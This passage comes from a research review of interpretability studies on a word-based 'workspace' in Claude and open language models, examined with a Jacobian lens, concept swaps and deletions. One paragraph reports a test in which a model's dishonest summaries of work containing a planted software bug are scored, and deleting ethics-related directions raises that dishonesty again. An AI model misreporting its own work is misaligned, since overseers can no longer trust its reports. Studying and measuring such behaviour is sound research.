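Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about numbers. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. The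 evidence for broadcast is therefore strong for countries but patchy for the other categories.

### Depth, capacity and connections

Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they show abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next, and in the last few layers they show the word Claude is about to write. The researchers call the middle layers the workspace band. They concede that the early readouts might be noisy because the lens fails there, not because those layers lack content.

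Another experiment found the same boundary without using the lens. It filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activity changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply at some threshold. Even with a balanced blend, the activity for individual sentences tended to match one country, much as people shown a barely visible image either see it or don't.

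This resembles ignition, but the remainder also became all-or-none, though somewhat later and less sharply than the J-space part. The change looks more like a general feature of how the middle layers resolve ambiguities than a gate into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues note that another group had already found such sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models.

One estimate of capacity counts how many lens vectors improve the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions would. The median is about 25. A test with word lists shows that many of these belong to a single idea. When Claude reads a list of unrelated words, the readout at any moment contains only about six of the words read so far across the whole band, and only one or two at any single layer. When Claude reads a list of animals, nearly all 80 animals in the test appear in the readout within the first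 few items, including ones it has not yet reached. If the list switches to colours, the animals disappear from the readout within a few words.

The network's structure also favours the J-space. Feed-forward blocks in the band amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, while the output directions of single neurons are not amplified in this way. When the researchers silenced the 1% of attention heads in the band that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another, Claude's success rate at naming a concept artificially added to its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Silencing random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

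### Fluency without the J-space

The most informative experiments in the study suggest that the J-space is not just the part of Claude that produces language, even though its contents are words. In these experiments, Claude needs one piece of information for several tasks, and the researchers change that information only in the J-space.

| What Claude has to do | Concept swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|
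| Continue a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Continues in fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence within it | Spanish for French | Still notices |
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish for French | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish for French | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue a text with lines of even length | Numbers in the forties for the sixties | Line breaks stay where they were |
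| Give the length of a line | Numbers in the forties for the sixties | "65" instead of "46" |
| Give the first letter of that length | Numbers in the forties for the sixties | "S" instead of "F" |

The word "Spanish" appears in the readout about equally often whether Claude has to name a passage's language, draw an inference from it, or continue the passage. Across eight passages, though, the swap changed almost every answer in the first two tasks and largely did not affect continuation. Claude can therefore continue a passage in its original language even when the swap makes it misidentify that language.

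Both sets of experiments have a gap. The Spanish swap covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude could still look back at a passage that was recognizably Spanish when continuing it. The line-length swap covered every position, but number words are absent from the readout when Claude merely continues the text, so there was almost nothing to swap. Claude still breaks lines at about the right width, so it must represent their length somehow without putting a number in the J-space until a question calls for one.

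In another experiment, Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the band hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake when told to name a different country. Both tasks call for a one-word country name, so they require the same fluency. But to name a different country, Claude also has to use the concept of France to override its tendency to say the word.

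In the broadest test, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, then ran Claude through 14 kinds of task. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Yet Claude could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify their sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It also kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. On analogies, summaries and sonnets, it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5.

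Claude's performance on school-level word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that written steps serve the same function as the J-space, since Claude can read an intermediate result from its own text instead of holding it internally.

On ordinary documents, the deletion changed most next-word predictions much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. Where it had a larger effect, Claude usually still wrote plausible, good English, but the text was more generic and no longer reflected the particular context. In one case, Claude could no longer use the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

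Part of this fluency comes from the test's design. The researchers never deleted a word that was among Claude's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning without impairing its ability to speak. The result shows only that Claude can write fluently without the *unspoken* words in the J-space. The experiment on attention heads had no such exemption, and its result was similar. Silencing the heads that relay the J-space changed Claude's most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

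Some of the damaged tasks also don't involve reasoning. Claude did badly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, although it still recalled facts well enough for MMLU. Unlike TriviaQA, MMLU supplies the possible answers, so the J-space may help Claude produce an answer from scratch even when little reasoning is needed. Alternatively, multiple-choice questions may just be easier for a damaged model, since it only has to rank the correct letter slightly above three others.

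Translation also collapsed, though it is a highly linguistic task. A translator has to express the meaning of one set of words in another, and a shared format would help with that kind of reuse. Continuing a Spanish text in Spanish requires no such transfer. So even among language tasks, the damage seems to depend on whether Claude must reuse a meaning in a new form.

These results make it hard to argue that the J-space exists to keep Claude's sentences fluent and grammatical. The general-intelligence explanation predicts them, because the tasks that suffer most are largely those that require Claude to use something it has inferred in a new way. But what a structure does in a trained network is weak evidence about where it came from, so the results don't show that the J-space didn't come from language. Claude may have acquired its reusable units by learning from text, then used them on problems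 that have little to do with writing well.

### A lens that can find only words

The lens has one vector per token, so everything it finds will look like a word or part of one. Concluding from its readouts that Claude reasons only in words would therefore be circular. If the real workspace also held a spatial layout, or a distinction that no language has a name for, the lens would return nothing useful or some loosely related words. For example, the vocabulary has several entries for "dog", differing in capitalization or language, but perhaps none for a dog that is chasing rather than being chased. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long use "W-space" for whatever space of representations actually functions as a workspace, and they expect the J-space to match it only in part.

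The best reply to the circularity objection comes from the two-step questions. The researchers built their representations for these questions without the lens, and the part outside the J-space had little effect of its own, regardless of how much of the variance it held. If that part held equally important wordless contents, it should have had a larger effect. But all the intermediate concepts in the test, such as China, have short, familiar names, so the result provides little evidence about the contents in dispute, which have no such names.

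A comparison using sparse autoencoders adds a little more evidence. These tools break a network's activity into many recurring features without consulting the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the features by how sharply each one points to a few words. Feed-forward blocks strongly amplify the most word-like features and hardly amplify the least word-like half. Many of the features that don't match words track syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. So the word-like features stand out even among features found by a different method. However, strong amplification doesn't show that the model uses these features flexibly. Directions that lead to words may be amplified simply because a language model has to produce words.

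Another way to test the link is to change what Claude would say. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. In one set, an earlier step had planted a fake software bug, and the model had to summarise the work. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although it had not been trained to write honest summaries. Deleting 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained version's score at 0.25. On a second set of tasks, deletion undid only part of the improvement. The directions that the lens picks out therefore seem to connect what a model is disposed to say with how it behaves when it isn't saying it.

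The contents are also more abstract than their labels suggest. When the team asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", English words for "big" appeared in the readout, and swapping them for "long" changed Claude's answer to the Chinese word for "long". The circuits that write Chinese can evidently use whatever the English label refers to. That could be a concept not tied to any language, or it could be English serving as a common internal language, since English probably dominates the training text.

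Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to longer words by averaging Claude's activity at points just before a given word. Using this version to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven makes Claude call the composer of *Swan Lake* German. The extended lens covers more words, but it still finds only contents that match a word on its list. A cleaner test would first find contents that many processes use, whatever their form, and only then check how many correspond to words. The same procedure would work on a network that has no vocabulary.

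### Is it a workspace?

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and their main disagreement is over how much the word "workspace" implies. Four of them doubt whether Claude's privileged representations form one system: Butlin, Plunkett and Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, and Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with separate mechanisms for each.

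The attention heads that relay the J-space are the best evidence of common machinery, because silencing a few of them impaired reports of many different concepts. Butlin and his co-authors find this suggestive but note that the scores used to identify the heads are averages, so a head could score well by relaying some parts of the J-space accurately and others poorly. They also stress that nobody yet knows how a content enters the J-space. In a unified system, what is already in the J-space should influence what enters next. The word lists are slight evidence of this, since animals stay in the readout until another category displaces them, but the mechanism can't be determined from the lists.

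Nanda prefers to call the structure a working memory. He finds overwhelming evidence that Claude keeps intermediate results there, but takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. "Working memory" is the more cautious description, and it fits the spider and arithmetic examples equally well.

If the structure were only storage, however, each circuit could use its own code, and we wouldn't expect a single France-to-China swap to change the answers to several unrelated questions. Nanda explains the common code by saying that many circuits need to read the same concept, which is also the core of the workspace idea. The working-memory account leaves out competition for entry and broadcast to separate specialist modules, for which the evidence is weakest. His reading also makes the structure less remarkable. If multi-step problems are enough to require such a memory, any network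 that solves them in one pass should have one, even if it has never processed language.

Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic commentators and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. But the first draft of their commentary raised several objections, and Anthropic ran new experiments in response. Dehaene and Naccache wanted evidence of ignition, and the experiment with blended countries provided some. They also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. The experiment with word lists lowered the figure to one or two ideas per layer.

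People also struggle to do two demanding things at once, so Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing Claude for the same interference. While copying out a sentence, Claude can keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in the J-space with no apparent conflict. When one of the two tasks is a sum, the answer and the fruit rarely appear at the same token, and the answer reaches the top of the readout in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude's capacity is limited, but perhaps not in the same way as ours.

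Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it has is probably very different from ours. Within a single pass, it also lacks the brain's recurrent loops. Gurnee and colleagues reply that stacked layers can imitate a fixed number of turns around a loop, and that Claude can extend this by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache concede that this may reduce the difference.

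They also suggested a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people seem to need awareness to link two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results suggest that deleting the J-space hurts Claude's prediction of the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. This is a little surprising because a transformer's attention heads can attend directly to the first word at any distance.

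Gurnee and colleagues claim that learning systems converge on such a structure, based on finding one in a language model. The differences between Claude and a brain lend the claim some weight. Only the brain has long-range loops, so they can hardly explain the likeness, and nobody designed Claude to have a workspace. The J-space is also present before post-training, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it.

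But that same result means language may still be the source, since pretraining taught the models to predict text. Dehaene and Naccache expect convergence in systems that must chain reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. A network could meet the first two conditions without language, but the third nearly requires it, at least in the form the lens measures. These conditions can't be separated using the Claude models in the study, because all of them are large, capable and fluent. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how early in pretraining the J-space emerges, or whether smaller models have a poorer one or none.

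## Small, open and partly trained language models

Small language models can write grammatical English and still fail at simple two-step questions. If workspace-like structures come from language, these models should have a clear one, but if they come from general intelligence, the structure should be faint and grow with ability. Researchers can make the same comparison within a single network during training, since models usually become fluent before they learn to reason.

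*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three sizes of Claude. Swapping lens vectors in two-step questions produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models also tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request, such as thinking about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. The general-intelligence explanation predicts this trend, but greater knowledge could also produce it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" can give the answer "6" only if the model knows how many legs an ant has, so a model that knows more will pass more of these trials even if its workspace is no better. Haiku is already a capable model, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that are fluent but weak.

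The J-space exists before post-training, but Gurnee and colleagues found that post-training changes its contents. When the pretrained model reads a user's message, its J-space holds properties of the user, whereas after post-training it sometimes holds the assistant's own possible reactions, such as empathy or a concern about safety. Dehaene and Naccache take this to mean that pretraining builds the workspace and post-training adds some self-monitoring.

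### A replication on an open model

In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. They used 25 passages of text instead of a thousand, but Anthropic's own checks suggest that 25 is plenty.

Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and Qwen was moderately successful at holding a concept in mind. The lens found the right unspoken concepts in multilingual questions and in text with typing errors. The middle layers again formed a distinct group, but it was messier, with two or three overlapping bands. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

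Two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answer, but swapping the answer itself worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, because some pairs of concepts may be related by simple addition:

Paris ≈ France + capital city

Beijing ≈ China + capital city

When asked for "the capital of the country that makes champagne", Qwen could get a general association with France from "champagne" and the need for a capital from the rest of the question, then add the two. In Claude, the two swaps take effect at different depths, which is evidence against this explanation, but they were about equally effective on some of the Qwen prompts the team examined. If Nanda is right, Qwen still has a reusable code for France, but the swap wouldn't show one step of reasoning passing its result to the next.

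In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted the lens to the same Qwen model with a thousand passages and had more success. Swaps gave the intended answer to 47 of 90 two-step questions. On the test that reuses one concept across many kinds of question, they succeeded in 80 of 192 trials, close to Sonnet 4.5's 76 at normal strength. These counts can't rule out Nanda's reading of the two-step questions, but they suggest that a shared format is not unique to Claude. Claude can usually name a concept that researchers have added to its activity, but Qwen never did so in 101 attempts.

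### Size or training?

In July 2026 an independent researcher ran the test on much smaller models, using a desktop computer and free cloud sessions. The models were two versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three Qwen3 models from 2025. One of the Qwen3 models, marked "Base" below, had no post-training. The researcher set the pass marks in advance and tried swaps only on two-step questions that the model had answered correctly.

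| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 90 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| Intermediate concept readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| Swap makes the new answer most likely | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |
| Swap puts the new answer in the top five | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 8 | 20 of 28 | 27 of 37 |
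| Activity along the lens's main directions, relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.00 |

The larger GPT-2 answered more questions correctly than the smallest Qwen3, but no swap put the new answer in its top five. On Qwen3, six of eight swaps did. If the two models were equally responsive, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The researcher concludes that the structure depends on modern pretraining, not on size or post-training.

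The evidence on post-training is fairly good, since the base model responds at least as well as its post-trained version. The evidence on size is weaker because every Qwen3 model in the set is larger than every GPT-2 model, so a threshold somewhere between 355 and 600 million parameters would produce the same results. "Modern pretraining" also covers several changes at once, including the data, architecture and tokenizer.

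Whether the structure grows with ability depends partly on which questions are counted. Among correctly answered questions, the success rate for swaps rises only from 38% to 49% across the three Qwen3 models. As a share of all 90 questions, it rises from 3% to 12% to 20%. The first measure better reflects how a model reasons when it does reason, and it puts the weakest model not far behind the strongest. However, the weakest model answered only eight questions correctly, so its 38% is very uncertain.

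All five models also did badly on a test that asked them to choose an item from a category. In each model, at most one valid answer was readable in the middle layers before the model gave it. The researcher infers that the models cannot report what is in their own workspace, but the models may instead choose the item late. Even in Claude, the clearest example of "Soccer" came from the last layer of the workspace band.

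### Models with other designs

Pythia-2.8B, an open transformer from 2023, helps separate the effects of size and training because it is larger than any Qwen3 model in the table but was pretrained much less extensively. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that swaps in Pythia produced the intended two-step answer in only 5 of 90 trials. Their swaps weren't identical to those on the Qwen3 models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the result makes a simple size threshold less likely.

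In that study, Wang and Reid mainly examined Mamba, a family of state-space models, which have no attention heads. Each layer instead keeps a running memory, called the recurrent state, and updates it at every token. Wang and Reid built a second lens to read this memory. One question implies Seattle by naming a landmark but never mentions the city. At one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the memory readout until the end of the question, even while it vanished from the residual stream. Across all six kinds of task they tried, reading the memory revealed Mamba-2's unspoken concepts better than reading the residual stream did.

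So a model can hold concepts of this kind without attention. But swaps gave the intended two-step answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials on the Mamba models, about the same as on Pythia. Since Pythia has attention, Mamba's lack of it is unlikely to be the main reason for its low scores.

Wang and Reid then tried a different edit, which always pushes towards the new concept. It put that concept among the five most likely next tokens in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and 298 of 399 on Pythia. But on two-step questions, the models often output the inserted concept instead of answering. If "Newton" replaces "Einstein" in a question about a first name, the right answer is "Isaac", and a model that outputs "Newton" has not used the new concept to find the answer.

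This looks like a structure that makes the model likely to say words without making their meanings available for reasoning. The output-format explanation easily accounts for this, because a model that must produce words needs such directions whether or not it reasons with them. But an overly strong edit could have the same effect by drowning out the rest of the question. On Mamba-3, editing only the memory gave the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the residual stream as well gave it in none.

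Wang and Reid's other study covers looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs all its layers four times, while the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn repeats a core of four layers. Both showed workspace-like contents that could steer their answers. Ouro correctly answered "lira" when asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Over its four loops, "Italy" grew stronger in the readout, while "euro" peaked in the second loop and then declined. Huginn incorrectly answered "euro", and "Italy" barely appeared in its readout. Both models write fluently enough to answer, so in this example the contents track reasoning rather than fluency.

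### A missing structure or a poor lens?

Ouro also shows how easily the lens can give a false negative. When Wang and Reid aimed it at the model's final output, it returned only punctuation for the first three loops, because the model recodes its contents between loops. They could read "Italy" from the second loop onward when they aimed the lens at the end of each loop instead.

GPT-2 may present a similar problem. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compared the Jacobian lens with the simpler logit lens, scoring each by how highly it ranked the word GPT-2 went on to produce. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It is meant to find unspoken concepts, so it needn't excel at predicting the next word, but it also did worse on words up to five tokens ahead, where it should have had an advantage. Leaving out the first 32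 tokens of each passage when fitting the lens improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

By contrast, the lens seems to work well in many other small models. In an example using Gemma-3-4B, a base model with no post-training, *J-Space* (2026) found "spiders" at the top of the readout several layers before the logit lens showed "spider". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of words. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of words halfway through the network but 98.7% about three-quarters of the way through. The lens vectors therefore steer small models towards words when added at the right depth,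 but the method selects them for this effect, so a separate test is needed to show whether the models reason with them.

A weak readout is hard to interpret because the lens averages over contexts. If a model has no common code for "France" and uses a different direction in each context, those directions will partly cancel, blurring the lens because the model lacks a shared format. But noise can also blur the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) treats most of the pairs of text positions in the average as noise and proposes keeping only the strongest. The readout also depends on the model's vocabulary. Nanda's team found that Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's readout when a sentence was ambiguous. They suspect that English-language models have the same state but no single token for it, in which case the lens would miss it.

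Failed swaps are just as ambiguous. Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for editing than for reading, because an imprecise swap leaves some of the old concept in place and adds noise along with the new one. This could explain why no swap worked in GPT-2, even though intermediate concepts were readable in more than half of its correct answers. A swap may also fail because the model doesn't know the answer that the new concept requires. Pythia answered only 19 of the 90 original questions correctly, so even a perfect swap would probably have failed most of the time.

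A fairer test would first check that the model can answer both versions of a question in plain text. It would then swap representations built without the lens, from average activity, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude. If GPT-2 still didn't respond to the swaps, the case that it lacks the structure would be much stronger.

### When the structure appears in training

Tracking one model through training would avoid many of the differences between model families. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lens data from 24 points in the training of an open model, but it describes only the lenses' geometry and includes no swaps. Simple measures of geometric similarity can also mislead. The lens for a randomly initialised network scores 0.51 against the finished model's lens on one such measure, because the residual stream carries much of its content forward unchanged in both networks.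 The score falls to 0.008 once that shared part is removed. Swaps at the same 24 points could show whether the structure appears at the same time as grammar or as two-step reasoning.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from each layer, and measured how abruptly their accuracy rose with depth. In Pythia-410M, the rise became steeper very early in training, at step 256. Steepness did not increase with model size, and it was lower in Mamba than in ordinary transformers. But by Rahbar's formula, the average transition is about 0.03 of a layer wide in ordinary transformers and 0.06 in Mamba, and measurements at whole layers can't distinguish those widths. An abrupt rise in accuracy also doesn't show that information has entered a shared channel, so these results are weak evidence about global-workspace-like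 structures.

Changing the training data would be even more informative. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models on formal derivations before ordinary text, and their middle layers were more compact and organised differently from those of models trained on text alone. Training on reasoning without everyday language can evidently have a lasting effect on the layers where workspace-like structures appear, although the comparison didn't test for a workspace. Training a model only on derivations or code would better separate the effects of natural language from those of reasoning, but derivations and code are also strings of discrete symbols. Studying diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once, would test the effect of model design instead, but there appears to be no Jacobian-lens study of them.

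### Which explanation fits best

The existing results are moderate evidence against the simplest language explanation. GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B both write readable English, yet swaps rarely or never redirect their reasoning. Fluency therefore does not seem to be enough, unless the lens caused the failures in both models. Pythia-1B's synergistic core apparently requires less than this kind of reuse does.

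A simple link between general ability and responding to swaps doesn't fit well either, because the smallest Qwen3 answers only 9% of two-step questions and still responds to swaps. The clearest thing the responsive models share is extensive recent pretraining. That favours an explanation based on training, but such training provides both more language and more practice at varied tasks, so it doesn't show which of them matters. If general intelligence is the source, varied practice could create a shared format before a model becomes good at using it. To test that, researchers could train two small models of the same design on equal amounts of text, one on simple stories and the other on a wide mixture of problems and subjects. If both became equally fluent but only the second responded to swaps, task demands would matter more than exposure to language.

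## Language models that read and make images

The text a language model reads can represent things other than language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude, in separate prompts, a face drawn in typed characters and the amino acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, written in letters. The Jacobian lens returned words for what Claude was reading, such as the protein's biological function, though these words appeared in neither prompt. They also weren't what Claude was about to write, since the tuned lens, which predicts the output, gave blank space for the face and the next letter of the sequence for the protein.

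So a word can enter the J-space without appearing in the input. But both the face and the protein reached Claude as ordinary tokens, and its training text probably included many typed faces and protein sequences with descriptions. A photograph is a harder case because it arrives as patches of colour, which are not in the vocabulary.

### Why the contents are words

People can hold an image, a tune or a planned movement in mind, but according to Anthropic, Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this could be because of the model's outputs alone, or its inputs and outputs together. They also say the lens may miss other kinds of content.

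If only a system's outputs determine what its workspace holds, we would expect the human workspace to include spatial layouts and intended movements that are hard to describe, because people move as well as speak. A language model that can also generate images could likewise develop a visual component in its workspace.

Inputs may matter too. A brain has to turn light and sound into muscle commands, which have a very different format, while a language model mostly receives and produces tokens.

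A model that reads only text but produces both text and images could help show whether a workspace's format depends on outputs alone or has to suit both inputs and outputs. If it depends on outputs alone, the model's workspace should have a visual component. If it has to suit both, the workspace should still rely on words. A model that reads images but writes only text can't separate these accounts, because words are both its only output and the only format its inputs and outputs share. A model that both reads and produces images can't separate them either, because both accounts then allow for a visual component.

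Such a model is harder to build than it sounds. Some models generate images one token at a time, with each token fed back as input before the next is produced, so they receive their own pictures as input. A cleaner test would use a model that sends instructions to a separate image generator and never receives the resulting image.

### From patches to words

The idea that language models translate other kinds of input into a common, language-like format is older than the Jacobian lens. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues named it the semantic hub hypothesis in 2024. They proposed that a language model represents inputs with the same meaning in one shared space, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code or pictures, and that researchers can read this space in the language that dominated the model's training.

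Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, applied the Jacobian lens to this question. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which reads images and writes text. Such a model has three parts. An encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, a connector converts these into vectors the language model can process, and the language model processes them alongside the tokens of the text prompt.

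Their lens measures how a small change at one patch affects the language model's final vectors at the text positions, averaged over many pairs of pictures and questions. They built a second lens for the language model's own layers, where a picture usually takes up far more positions than a question. If a picture fills 900 positions and the question 100, a plain average gives the picture nine-tenths of the weight, so they averaged the image, text and formatting tokens separately and weighted the three groups equally.

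At first, the readouts from pictures were nearly useless, because "photo" and "image" ranked near the top whatever the picture showed. Once Huang and Wang subtracted the average activity for ordinary photographs, the names of particular objects rose in the ranking. They could also map these names to parts of the picture. In a kitchen scene, patches over the fruit gave "banana" and "apple", and a separate map of colours gave "yellow" and "red" in the same places. In a desk scene, the readout for the region of a plant pot was "cup" at layer 18 of the encoder and "plant" at layer 25.

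The lens measures what a patch will tend to make the language model say, which depends on everything between the patch and the output, so its results don't show that the encoder itself thinks in words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compared the activity of Qwen3-VL's patches with the activity of text-only language models for a set of words. It found no detectable similarity in how the two arranged the concepts, with a correlation of 0.07 where chance alone could give 0.12. The lens vectors at the same patches did resemble those of the language models, with a correlation of 0.33. The patches seem to have their own format, and the lens picks out the directions in it that lead to words.

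Object names are less readable in the language model's first layers than at the end of the encoder. They then become more readable than before in the later layers that Huang and Wang identify as the likely workspace. This happens even when the prompt contains no question, so something in those layers moves visual information towards words before any task requires it.

### Selection and reuse

A workspace should hold what the task needs and leave out the rest. To test this, Huang and Wang took 100 photographs, each with three target objects, and wrote one question per object that identified it by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it. They counted a photograph as a success at a given layer only if each of the three questions made its target object more readable than the other two. Successes were close to zero in the early layers of the language model and rose sharply in the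 workspace layers. They rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions explains only a small part of the effect.

Huang and Wang took these readings just before the answer, when the object's name was also the word the model was about to write, so some of the apparent selection may be the model preparing to write that word. Two of their examples are harder to explain this way. In a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, asking about the object on the left also made "blue" more readable through much of the workspace, though the question wasn't about colour. When they told the model to ignore the book and name the other object, "book" was less readable than when they asked directly about the cup, although the answer was "cup" both times.

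They also tested whether the model reasons with what it recognises. Given a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, it answers "Ottawa". Swapping the single lens vector for "Canada" with the one for "Australia" changed its answer about which country the flag represents, but not its answer about the capital. A broader edit changed the capital to "Canberra". For this edit, they selected the lens vectors that together best reconstructed the model's activity for each country, then replaced all activity along those directions with that from a run with the Australian flag.

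Across 50 flags, five such vectors per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals, while about eight vectors for different forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half. For Canada, a larger set of 25 includes the vector for "maple", which has the third-largest weight in the reconstruction although it ranks only 116th in the readout. A flag therefore seems to produce a representation that includes much more than the country's name.

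The model may hold something partly visual, such as a red leaf on a white field, which the lens approximates with the nearest words. But people also associate the word "maple" with Canada, so it could equally belong to an ordinary verbal concept. Testing whether the picture causes the spread requires running the same edits on the same model with the country's name in place of its flag.

The broader edit also has a weakness. It inserts activity from a run in which the model was working out Australia's capital, and in the main experiment it covers every layer of the language model, so the activity from later layers could already contain part of the answer. Huang and Wang reduced this risk by excluding the names of capitals from the selected vectors, but lens vectors overlap, so a direction labelled "Australia" may still partly encode "Canberra". The swaps in Claude avoided this problem because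 they didn't insert activity from a run that had already reached the new answer.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that a model can use content from a picture in many ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow took lens vectors from language models, including three that had processed only text, and converted them to fit the image patches of the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. They used a single rotation, fitted on 1,446 other words. They then put two photographs of dogs side by side and added the converted difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors to the patches on the left. The model's answer changed to an elephant for the left photograph and remained a dog for the right. Across 24 pairs of objects, the edit changed only the answer for the intended half in 92% of tests.

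That effect could be just a push towards saying "elephant" when asked about the left side, so they also asked ten questions about visual attributes that never mention the object type. With the edit, the answers shifted towards the new object on 74% of these questions, compared with 6% without it and 17–21% with a written prefix instead. One change at the patches therefore alters the answers to different questions in ways that suit each question, as broadcast requires.

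### The heads that direct attention

*Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) partly explains how a model selects a particular part of a picture. Gandikota and Bau looked for attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that follow whatever the model is describing. They showed the model six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. A head scored highly if it attended to the panel in question. They kept the top 100 of the language model's 1,152 heads, and most of the highest scorers were in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

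When the model narrates a strip freely, these heads shift their attention from panel to panel along with the text. To test whether the heads control the description, Gandikota and Bau forced them to attend to one chosen panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same intervention on random heads did not redirect the answer, and applying it to all the heads made the output nonsensical. When they switched the target partway through a description, the model finished describing the first panel within a few words and began describing the new one.

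Gurnee and colleagues speculate that gaze heads work like the heads that relay the J-space in Claude. Later work suggests a narrower role. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traced several stages in a task where a model reads out a series of panels, and found a different group of heads for each stage. Gandikota and Bau's top 100 gaze heads include 23 of the 32 heads that read the current panel, but only four of the 16 that relay information and none of the 16 that choose the language of the answer. Gaze heads therefore appear to fetch visual information, while other heads pass it on. This is closer to bringing information into the workspace than to broadcasting it, and nobody has yet explained how information enters the workspace in Claude.

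Gandikota and Bau found similar heads in models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and in several other designs. But some families whose image encoder stayed frozen during training had no comparable set of heads. Connecting an encoder to a transformer is evidently not enough to produce the mechanism, and how the combination is trained also matters.

### How to look for a visual workspace

None of these experiments tests the prediction about models that generate images. Qwen3-VL writes only text, and Huang and Wang left image positions out of their list of outputs because the model produces nothing there. Murphy and Brostow used SDXL, which generates images from a written prompt. Adding converted vectors from text-only models made the new object appear in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors. But they added the vectors in the part of SDXL that encodes the prompt, so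 the result shows that one model's vectors for words can stand in for another's. It doesn't show whether anything in a language model is visual.

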